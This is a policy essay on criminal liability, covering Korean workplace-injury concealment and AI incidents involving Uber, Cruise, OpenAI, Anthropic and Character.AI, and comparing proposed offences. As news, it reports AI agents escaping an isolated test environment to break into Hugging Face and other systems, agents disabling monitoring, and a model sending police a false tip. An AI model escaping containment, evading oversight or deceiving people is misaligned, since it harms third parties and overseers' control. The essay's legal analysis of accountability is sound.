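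Korean employers were hiding injuries long before the Serious Accidents Punishment Act. Under a common private agreement called *gong-sang*, the employer pays for an injured worker's treatment and the worker does not claim on the official insurance, which keeps the injury out of the statistics. *Mining Hidden Knowledge About Illegal Compensation for Occupational Injury* (Min, Song and colleagues, 2019) analysed 2,210 online documents about the practice from 2006 to 2017, taken from a service where labour attorneys answer questions. By far the most common subject was whether to accept such a deal or make a claim. Subcontractors and day labourers also featured prominently.

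Official figures also suggest that some Korean employers hide injuries. In 2014 Korea reported non-fatal injuries at about a fifth of the average rate for OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, but had the highest rate of workplace deaths among them. Differences in how countries count injuries explain some of the gap. But it seems unlikely that workplaces with so many deaths would be unusually good at preventing lesser injuries, and an employer could easily hide a broken arm.

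All of this evidence dates from at least four years before the Act took effect, so fear of the Act cannot have caused the concealment. Employers wanted to avoid prosecution under the older safety law, higher insurance premiums and, in construction, limits on bidding for public contracts. Higher premiums and bidding limits hurt the company, and would encourage concealment even if no executive could go to prison. The number of documents rose from 49 in 2006 to 386 in 2017, but perhaps only because more people were asking for advice online.

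The Act could have increased concealment. A minor injury does not usually expose the chief executive to prosecution, but reporting it puts a hazard on record, and that record could become evidence if the same machine later kills someone. The Act could also have reduced concealment, by giving chief executives a reason to find out what their site managers were hiding. In the 2025 survey for the union federation's research institute, managers rated openness about safety information favourably, which is some evidence that the Act reduced concealment.

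Surveys of workers could help to settle this, because they don't depend on the employer's honesty. In the 2024 study by Min and colleagues, 1.4% of workers said they had been injured in the past year. That question included minor injuries, so researchers would need to ask about injuries serious enough for the official insurance. They could survey workers in businesses with just under and just over five employees, and compare the answers with official injury records. If the gap between the two grew after January 2024 only in the businesses that the Act covers, the Act would be a likely cause.

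### Just culture and the objection about executives

Many people in aviation and medicine favour a "just culture", in which organisations punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. A 2014 European Union regulation on aviation reporting takes this approach, protecting people whose actions were reasonable given their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations. One common test is whether a similarly trained colleague could have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual will not stop the next person from making it, and the organisation should change the situation.

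This is harder to apply to executives. A controller's mistake may take seconds, in circumstances that someone else created. An executive who cuts the maintenance budget usually has weeks to decide, can ask for advice, and leaves a record in minutes and emails. Giving executives immunity would produce much less new information than giving it to controllers, because other people already know about the decision, and it would excuse the person with the most power to prevent harm. The test of what a colleague would have done is also too generous for executives. If every builder sets impossible deadlines, an executive who does the same would pass the test even though workers die as a result.

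Executives decide whether a company has a reporting system and who runs it, and they affect whether workers trust it. If reports can help convict them, executives have a reason to keep the system small or send reports through the company's lawyers. A gross negligence standard already protects executives who make honest mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of two safety projects on good advice. It is harder to decide how to treat the warnings that an executive received.

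### Keeping reports and prosecutions apart

One solution is to bar prosecutors from using a worker's near-miss report against that worker, but let them use it to show that the chief executive was warned and did nothing. The United States has separated reporting from enforcement in aviation since 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA rather than the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but not if the incident was an accident or a crime.

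If the law protects only the people who write reports, executives still have a reason to avoid receiving them, so the law also has to penalise executives for not knowing about hazards. In the earlier example, a near-miss system cut the yearly chance of a death from 2% to 1% but slightly raised the chief executive's risk of conviction. Suppose instead that having no such system counts as a serious breach, so 70% of deaths lead to a conviction whether or not the company has one. Introducing the system would then cut the executive's risk from 1.4% to 0.7%. If courts also treat a record of acting on warnings as a good defence, and the conviction rate with the system falls to 30%, the risk would drop to 0.3%.

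Legislators can also make concealment a separate offence. Suppose an executive would lose 100 units by admitting a fault, and the same amount if a hidden fault came to light, which has a 20% chance of happening. Hiding the fault carries an average loss of 20, so the executive hides it. To reverse that choice, the law would have to add a penalty of more than 400 for concealment. If it also reduced the loss from admission to 40, any added penalty above 100 would be enough. Leniency for reporting and punishment for concealment therefore work better together than either does alone, and Denmark combined them for its air traffic controllers.

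In October 2017, Korea made it a crime for employers to hide a workplace injury, too late to have much effect on the documents that Min, Song and colleagues studied. The penalty is up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won. That may be enough to discourage *gong-sang* for a broken arm, if inspectors find enough cases. It is a weak threat to an executive who hides an injury to keep it from becoming evidence in a later prosecution, because the Serious Accidents Punishment Act sets a minimum prison term of one year for a death.

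Under an American law passed in 2000, anyone who deliberately misleads the road safety regulator about a vehicle defect that has killed or seriously injured someone can face up to 15 years in prison. But a person who did not know at the time that the false report would lead to such an accident can escape punishment by correcting it within a reasonable time. An executive who inherits a misleading report from a predecessor, or has second thoughts about one, therefore has a strong reason to tell the regulator before anyone else is hurt.

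## AI incidents and who has answered for them

Incidents involving AI have led to far too few criminal investigations to measure deterrence. So far, prosecutors have been able to pursue drivers and one company, but no executive.

### Uber and Cruise

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had written the driving software, fitted it to a Volvo and put the car on public roads, so it was the developer, integrator and deployer. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to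 take over in an emergency but was looking down. A television show was streaming on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

The board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, had cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier, and did little to check that drivers were watching the road. Five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, had warned senior people in the unit by email about frequent collisions and badly trained drivers.

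In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced there was no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Nobody who made the decisions about crews, braking or software faced charges.

An Australian prosecutor would have had a stronger case, because company officers there must verify that safety processes are in place, and Miller's email would have been evidence that the unit's leaders knew they were not. Arizona had no such duty, so prosecutors would have had to prove that a particular manager's own criminal negligence caused the death. California prosecutors also charged the driver and not the manufacturer, and the driver also received probation, after a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran a red light in 2019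 and killed two people.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, faced a criminal charge over its report of a crash rather than the crash itself. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials the morning after the crash.

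Federal prosecutors charged Cruise with submitting a false report to influence an investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted doing so and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions for three years. The regulator had already imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million. The chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine other senior people, but prosecutors charged none of them. The fine was among the smallest costs of the affair. A month after the agreement, General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis.

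Prosecutors may find a false report easier to prove than unsafe engineering, because they can compare what the company wrote with what its staff knew. They used the same approach against Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's chief security officer. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a theft of customers' data. He received probation. The case shows that an American technology executive can be convicted for hiding an incident, even one that injured nobody, though it did not involve AI.

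### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

In April 2026 James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over a shooting that had killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Uthmeier said the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT for advice on weapons and timing, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

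Under Florida law, someone who aids or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, but judges normally tell juries that a helper is guilty only if he or she consciously intended the crime to happen. In the press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier says that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". But ChatGPT can't be a defendant, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting or was reading the conversations as they took place.

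A charge based on negligence or recklessness would fit the facts more easily. Collins reports in *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges* that Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks such a charge would probably need internal documents showing that the company knew about the risk of deadly misuse and did not take it seriously enough. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the crime.

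Uthmeier's subpoenas seek this kind of evidence. They demand OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm others and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demand charts showing its executives and senior managers on three dates, the first in March 2024 and the last on the day of the shooting. News From The States reports that the first subpoena was meant to establish who designed and enforced the policies. New Zealand's case against the owners of Whakaari failed for lack of evidence about what each director had done.

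The investigation was still under way in September 2026, when Uthmeier also said he would seek new laws to punish chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). By early December he had announced no charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

Uthmeier's civil case has gone further. In June he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing both of ignoring safety warnings and misleading the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists ten counts, including negligence, and a demand for up to $10,000 for each violation. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that in September a federal judge returned the case to Florida's own courts. Uthmeier then asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models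 until it added safety measures, according to Kveglis's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (2026). The case could cost Altman money but could not send him to prison, and companies often cover such costs for their executives.

A shooting in Canada illustrates how an investigation like Florida's could backfire by discouraging AI companies from monitoring their users. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), OpenAI had earlier flagged her conversations and suspended her account but reportedly did not tell the police. The province has sued the company. Lior, a law professor, would support a narrow duty to warn the authorities, but points out that a broad one could lead companies to monitor less so that they don't learn of threats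 they would have to act on. She would limit the duty to cases that a human reviewer has seen. Companies could still avoid it by employing fewer reviewers, unless the law also required them to check for threats.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later called the episode a "warning shot". It had been running the test with reduced safeguards, according to Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). In a civil complaint against OpenAI and four other developers, four advocacy groups allege that OpenAI took days to discover what had happened (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

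State attorneys general responded first. More than a dozen asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, and in August Alabama issued a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws. California sued on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and says the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

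Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public enough to be a "public nuisance" and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from these practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The case is civil, so it cannot end in a conviction. But a court order could change how OpenAI works more directly than a fine would, because a company that disobeys one can be held in contempt.

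Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report it published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Other developers will notice that the state is using these disclosures against OpenAI. Slabe reports that Anthropic, another leading developer, reviewed its own tests after the break-in and disclosed three intrusions that nobody had noticed. If disclosures like these mainly lead to lawsuits, companies have less reason to carry out such reviews, as with the near-miss reports discussed earlier. Bonta would presumably answer that OpenAI has disclosed too little, since he also accuses it of a lack of transparency.

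### Whether any AI executive has faced charges

As of early December 2026, no AI executive appears to have been charged with a crime over harm that an AI system caused. *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026) is therefore close to right about criminal law, though Florida's civil suit against Altman is an exception.

Prosecutors have charged AI executives with defrauding investors. The US Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) announced charges of securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft against Joanna Smith-Griffin, whose company made a chatbot for schools. Prosecutors need no new legal theory for such a case, because a person made the statements to investors and stood to gain from them.

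French prosecutors have come closer to charging executives over what an AI system produced. In February 2026 they searched the Paris offices of the social network X in an investigation partly about sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial produced by its chatbot, Grok. They summoned Elon Musk, who controls X, and Linda Yaccarino, its former chief executive, to voluntary interviews as the people who had managed the company, but a summons of this type is not a charge.

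In October, US Senator Bernie Sanders called for the prosecution of AI chief executives after one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to International Business Times' *Sanders Calls For Criminal Prosecution of AI CEOs* (2026). In Pennsylvania, making a false report is an offence only if the person knows the information is false. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the tip when the model sent it, so the offence doesn't apply. Several senators want to fill such gaps with new civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI.

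### How these cases compare with workplace deaths

Vasquez's conviction resembles the Korean trials in which drivers and site managers were convicted. Her mistake happened in the seconds before the death, and a camera in the car recorded it. Uber's decision to use one driver instead of two may have mattered as much, but a prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that a second person would have been watching the road and reacted in time.

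In OpenAI's two cases, no employee had a role equivalent to the driver's. The person closest to the Florida deaths was a user of the product. The people closest to the Hugging Face intrusion were probably the staff who had set up the test. If any prosecution over a similar incident follows the workplace pattern, an engineer who misconfigured a test will be easier to charge than an executive who set its deadline.

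The Hugging Face intrusion also killed nobody, so neither Korea's Act nor any industrial manslaughter law covers it. Australia's offences of exposing people to risk don't require an injury, but the risk must be to health or safety, and a break-in at a software company mainly threatens data. The same agents could have done much more harm in a hospital's network, so whether such a failure kills anyone depends partly on luck, as it does with the two managers who ignore the same brake fault.

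The victims of AI incidents can also be anywhere, whereas a workplace death brings an inspector to a known address, usually within hours. According to the advocacy groups' complaint, AI agents from several companies gained access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got past a paywall protecting vote counts in Georgia. No single authority is responsible for all of these victims, and some may not want a prosecution. Slabe notes that Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing it, a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A dead worker's family has no commercial reason to stay on good terms with the employer.

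Remote harm is also harder to count. The complaint describes companies investigating dozens of incidents, then hundreds, then thousands. Some of that increase must have come from companies looking harder, just as Danish air traffic controllers reported far more incidents once the law protected them. Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed before July 2026, so researchers could not use these totals to test whether a new law had made AI safer.

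The biggest problem for existing criminal law is the lack of a human perpetrator. Slabe explains that a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a series of crimes. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, and English law holds it responsible for crimes its senior managers commit, but an AI agent is neither an employee nor a senior manager. An executive who did not order or foresee the break-in did not commit those crimes either.

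This is a problem for crimes that depend on intent, such as hacking or murder, but much less of one for crimes of neglect. The court convicted Park Soon-kwan because he had not managed a known danger at Aricell. Nobody had set fire to the batteries, and the same charge would have applied if a robot had stacked them. Offences of this type could apply to the people who run AI companies if legislators extended them to the right kinds of harm.

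Proving neglect would still be difficult, because courts need a standard to measure it against. Builders, for example, know how high a guardrail should be. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms about reasonable precautions in AI are only now emerging, and that people suing AI companies would probably have to prove negligence. A prosecutor would have a harder task if they had to show that an executive's conduct fell far below those norms.

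### What current AI laws add

New AI laws are starting to set such norms. They apply mainly to developers of the most powerful models, and they punish companies rather than executives.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; protect whistleblowers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
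| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models; assess and reduce serious risks; keep models secure | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The American duties in the table apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027, is similar but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike a duty to report incidents, an audit could reveal a weakness before an incident occurs.

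None of the three state laws makes it a crime for an executive to neglect the company's duties. The EU Act sets fines for businesses that supply or use AI systems, including sole traders. It sets none for directors over a company's breach, although member states have some freedom to set their own penalties. The highest fines, for banned uses of AI, are €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have not yet taken effect.

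California's maximum fine is less than a day's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Under the EU's 3% rule, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could owe €600 million, and a fine that large is more likely to change what its board approves. Shareholders pay the fines in both places, so the threat to executives is indirect.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Slabe cites two legal analysts who concluded that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. The EU's definition is wider because it includes serious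 harm to property.

These laws may matter more as sources of evidence. A developer that publishes a framework has put in writing what it considers reasonable care, and a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer could later use that against it. But California punishes a developer for breaking its own framework, so a cautious company will promise vaguer and less demanding measures unless regulators and auditors insist on detail.

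Executives currently face a real risk of prison only if they lie to officials. The federal law that prosecutors used against Cruise also applies to individuals and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. An executive who knowingly signed a false incident report meant to influence a federal investigation could be charged under it, but one who never asked whether the tests were safe would probably face no charges.

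### Character.AI and the company that cannot pay

A fine also works only if the company can pay it. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. Parents sued it over the deaths of children who had used the service. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won its platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement.

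If a state had fined Character.AI $100 million for its treatment of children, it would probably collect little or nothing, because a fine that compensates nobody ranks behind ordinary creditors in an American liquidation. Ranking the fine equally with those creditors would be worse, because it would reduce what was left for suppliers, lenders and any families with unpaid claims. The buyer would not normally pay the fine either, since courts usually let a bankrupt company sell its business free of its debts. The company says the service will keep running.

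In 2024, long before Character.AI failed, Google paid about $2.7 billion for a licence to its technology and hired its two founders. Character.AI used the payment largely to buy out its shareholders, so the people who had gained most from its early, fast growth had little left to lose. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punishing individuals when fines can't deter enough applies well here, as it does to a small building contractor.

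Bankruptcy does not protect a former executive from prosecution, and parents had already named both founders personally in civil suits. But a prosecutor could not have charged them with a crime under any of the AI laws in the table.

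## Proposed crimes for AI companies and their executives

Some reformers want to fill the gaps in existing criminal law by making companies criminally liable for what their AI systems do. Others want to punish executives for their own decisions.

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes a failure-to-prevent offence for AI companies, modelled on a British fraud law. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent, subsidiary or anyone else performing services for it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone senior knew about the fraud. The only penalty is a fine. The organisation has a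 defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none.

To convict a company of Slabe's offence, prosecutors would have to prove that it developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company would avoid conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to stop the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

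Unlike the fraud offence, Slabe's does not require anyone to have committed another crime, which removes the biggest obstacle under existing law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts expect criminal investigations of the recent AI break-ins to face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack.

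Making the company prove that it took reasonable precautions would matter most in close cases. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a company's precautions were unreasonable. The jury should acquit if prosecutors have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, but under Slabe's rule it should convict, because the company has not shown that its precautions were probably reasonable.

Even so, British experience suggests that prosecutions would be rare. Parliament created offences of failing to prevent tax evasion in 2017, but the tax authority began its first prosecution of a company only in August 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The offence of failing to prevent fraud took effect the following month. Warlow and Clegg's *The failure to prevent fraud offence* reported that there had been no charges or confirmed investigations six months later, and Clifford Chance's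 *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) still described enforcement as limited after a year. Some delay was inevitable, because the offence does not apply to earlier frauds and investigating a company takes a long time.

In 2018, a jury rejected the defence to Britain's similar bribery offence and convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm that had argued its procedures were adequate. The judge imposed no penalty because the firm had stopped trading and had no money.

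Slabe accepts that convictions would be rare and says the aim is to change how the industry behaves. Lawyers quoted in the International Bar Association's *Anti-corruption* would similarly judge the fraud offence by whether compliance standards improve. But Korean companies improved their compliance records without clearly reducing deaths. Saunders' *Failure to prevent fraud offence* lists risk assessments, training, audits and written policies among the procedures in the official fraud guidance, and a company can do all of these well or only on paper. An AI statute could reduce this problem by tying the defence to specific safeguards, such as actually cutting the company's test environment off from the internet.

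Slabe's offence would apply to the company, so it would affect the executives who control the budget only indirectly. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison, but the AI proposal has no equivalent. Britain also left individuals out of its fraud offence. The UK government's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* factsheet explains that it would be disproportionate to prosecute someone who neither consented to the fraud nor knew about it.

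A conviction could still lead to more than a fine. Slabe suggests that courts could order a company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. Losing its best model for six months could cost a large developer far more than any fine in the current American AI laws.

### Treating the AI system's conduct as the company's own

In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) proposes to extend existing corporate liability rather than create a new crime. American law holds companies responsible for what their employees do at work, partly because companies control that conduct and benefit from it. Diamantis argues that the same is true of AI, so a system's conduct should count as the company's if the company has substantial control over the system and benefits substantially from it.

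One of Diamantis's examples is Wanda Holbrook, who died in 2015 when a robot at a car plant entered an area it was not supposed to and crushed her head. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply claim that one of them had killed her, so he had to look for an earlier careless act that had led indirectly to her death. Under Diamantis's test, a court could treat the robot's movement as the act of any company that controlled the robot and benefited from it.

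The test establishes only that the company acted, so prosecutors would usually also have to prove that it was at fault. Diamantis mentions several ways to do this, such as asking what an average company of similar size and structure would have known or intended, or inferring intent from a pattern of harmful conduct. In a related paper summarised in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he argues that the law must sometimes treat companies as knowing what is stored on their servers and intending the decisions their automated systems produce. Executives could then no longer protect the company by leaving warnings unread, but they would have a reason to delete logs early.

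Slabe objects that precautions would not affect a company's guilt under this approach. The objection is strong against *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022), which would make a company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. An American company can be guilty of an employee's crime even if it had a good compliance programme. The objection is weaker against the 2021 article, which criticises that rule and leaves room for a test of fault that takes precautions into account.

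Slabe's other objections concern proof. A single intrusion does not establish a pattern, and investigating what a large group of AI agents did is complex and expensive. Prosecutors would also have to fit the AI system's conduct to the definition of an existing crime.

Diamantis also warns of companies replacing employees with software partly to avoid liability, a kind of blame shifting with no close parallel in the Korean cases. In *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, he told Corporate Crime Reporter that companies do this, though he knew of no memo recommending it. He added that the Arizona prosecutor reportedly declined to charge Uber because no individual employee had the state of mind that manslaughter requires.

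An online forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further than either proposal. Under its proposal, whoever deploys a model would be criminally liable for everything it does, however careful they had been. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI intended the act. The post argues that companies would then spend money on reducing harm rather than on procedures that make them look blameless. One reader replied that if your dog bites someone, you should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat you as if you had bitten the victim yourself.

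No-fault liability would deal with the paperwork problem better than Slabe's offence does, because a company whose system had caused harm could not use its records as a defence. But courts would also convict companies that had done everything right, and people would soon stop seeing a conviction as a sign of wrongdoing. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

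### Charging the executives

Tsetis, who co-founded a company that sells hair-growth supplements and now invests in Anthropic and xAI, wants executives to face personal consequences for releasing a system they know poses serious risks, for underfunding the safety team or ignoring its warnings, and for hiding problems from regulators and the public. He would not punish executives for every failure, and he does not say whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

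Baker (2026) argues in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* that prosecutors can already charge AI executives with criminal negligence. He says executives know that AI is potentially very dangerous, so they should face prison if they proceed without proper safeguards and someone gets hurt, even if they didn't know about the particular fault that caused the harm.

Suppose a safety team asks for a two-month delay after finding that a new AI agent sometimes escapes its test environment. The chief executive releases the agent on schedule, and it disables a hospital's records system, which leads to a patient's death. The executive knew about a serious risk and ignored a warning, so both Tsetis and Baker would want the executive to face consequences. Now suppose the team never ran the test because the chief executive had cut its budget. The executive did not know about the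 fault, but Tsetis's rule on underfunding and Baker's broader idea of negligence could still apply.

Of the conduct Tsetis lists, underfunding is the most direct test of how an executive used control of the budget, but it is the hardest to define. Among the Korean builders compared earlier, the one that cut safety spending most had the largest fall in its contractors' injury rate. If underfunding were a crime, an AI company could protect its chief executive by moving staff and computing power into the safety budget without making its models safer. Ignoring a specific warning would be a better offence, because a court could compare what the safety team asked for with what the executive did.

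Baker relies on criminal negligence, but his comparison with drunk driving suggests a different kind of law. A driver commits a crime by exceeding a fixed alcohol limit, even if nobody gets hurt, and police can test for this at the roadside. AI safety has no such limit. Criminal negligence usually requires harm and a gross departure from reasonable care, and American law seldom applies it when the damage is only to property or data. A prosecutor might therefore be able to use it in one of Baker's examples, where hacked traffic lights cause fatal crashes, but probably not in another, where an AI system destroys a bank's records.

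General knowledge that AI is dangerous may not be enough either. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that responsibility will depend on what companies knew while developing their models and what guardrails they had. He compared them to the owner of a tiger who leaves the cage unlocked. The tiger's owner knows the danger of an unlocked cage, whereas an AI executive could often argue that nobody had foreseen the particular failure.

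### False and missing safety information

Two British laws make it a crime to mislead a safety regulator. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should have provided. The company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it can also be guilty. They face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. The government says it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

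The Online Safety Act 2023, written mainly for social networks and search engines, relies less on proving what a manager knew. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company ignores the demand or knowingly gives false information, the named manager is also guilty unless he or she took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years. The manager must have a significant role in deciding how the relevant activities are run, which makes it harder for a company to name someone expendable.

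The Online Safety Act also creates an offence of disobeying certain orders. When Ofcom finds that a company has failed in its duties to protect children, it can order specific changes. A company that has no reasonable excuse for not making them may commit a crime, and so may officers whose consent, connivance or neglect contributed to the failure. A regulator could use the same approach for AI, for example by ordering a developer to isolate its test systems before it runs another cyberattack evaluation. Prosecutors would then need to prove only that the company disobeyed the order, not how much care a reasonable developer would have taken.

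### Proof, prevention and disclosure

The table compares the proposals on the points where workplace laws have had most trouble.

| Design | What prosecutors would find hardest to prove | What it rewards | Effect on disclosure | Who faces the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent harm (Slabe) | That the AI system caused the harm | Precautions that a court will recognise | Encourages testing, but makes ignored warnings costly | The company |
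| AI conduct as company conduct (Diamantis) | The company's fault | Depends on how courts judge fault | Gives companies a reason to delete logs | The company |
| Knowing release (Tsetis) | What the executive knew | Acting on warnings | Discourages staff from writing warnings down | The executive |
| Criminal negligence (Baker) | How much care was reasonable | Prevention, once standards exist | Ignorance is a weaker excuse | The executive |
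| Misleading a regulator | That the company held the missing facts | Honest reports | Encourages disclosure, but only of what the company has found out | The company and some managers |

Tsetis's rule on knowing release has the same weakness as Korea's Act, because executives are legally safer if they receive no written warning. Tsetis says personal liability instead made him want to hear about problems early. His is only one account, and he had good reason to present his business favourably, but it is plausible where the law also punishes ignorance, as Australia's due diligence rules do.

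Slabe's reversed burden of proof has a similar advantage, since a developer that ran no tests would struggle to prove it had been careful. A developer might still avoid a particular test if it expected to find a fault it could not afford to fix. A reader of the forum post argued that no-fault liability would remove the incentive to avoid such tests, because evidence of a known risk could not make the company more guilty. But in Arlen and Kraakman's model, which also assumes liability without fault, companies still have a reason to avoid collecting evidence. No-fault liability therefore encourages testing only if the authorities would probably trace the harm to the company anyway.

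Misleading a regulator is the easiest offence to prove, as the Cruise case suggests, and criminalising it could make other enforcement more effective by giving regulators better evidence. But it doesn't make a company safe, because a developer could truthfully report that it had done almost no testing without committing the offence. Governments would also have to impose a duty to test.

### Objections to prosecution

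The lack of an agreed standard of care is a serious problem for any offence based on negligence, but it may be temporary. Tsetis reports that in September 2026 the leaders of several of the largest AI companies signed an accord at the White House, committing them to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. The accord is voluntary, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that American civil courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

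Prosecutors also don't need a complete standard to identify the worst conduct. According to Slabe, Anthropic said that some of its test environments were open to the internet because of a misunderstanding. A court might accept that explanation for an early incident, but would find it much harder to accept from a developer that made the same mistake a year after the Hugging Face intrusion became known across the industry.

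People also need fair warning of what the law forbids, and a phrase like "reasonable precautions" gives little. Diamantis concedes that his test is vague but argues that companies would find ways round a precise rule, which would also soon be out of date. He points out that American workplace law already uses standards such as "reckless disregard". These arguments are more convincing for fining companies than for imprisoning people. Legislators who want to imprison executives could limit the offence to gross negligence, or to disobeying a regulator's order, which gives the company explicit warning. Britain's fraud law also requires the government to publish guidance on reasonable procedures.

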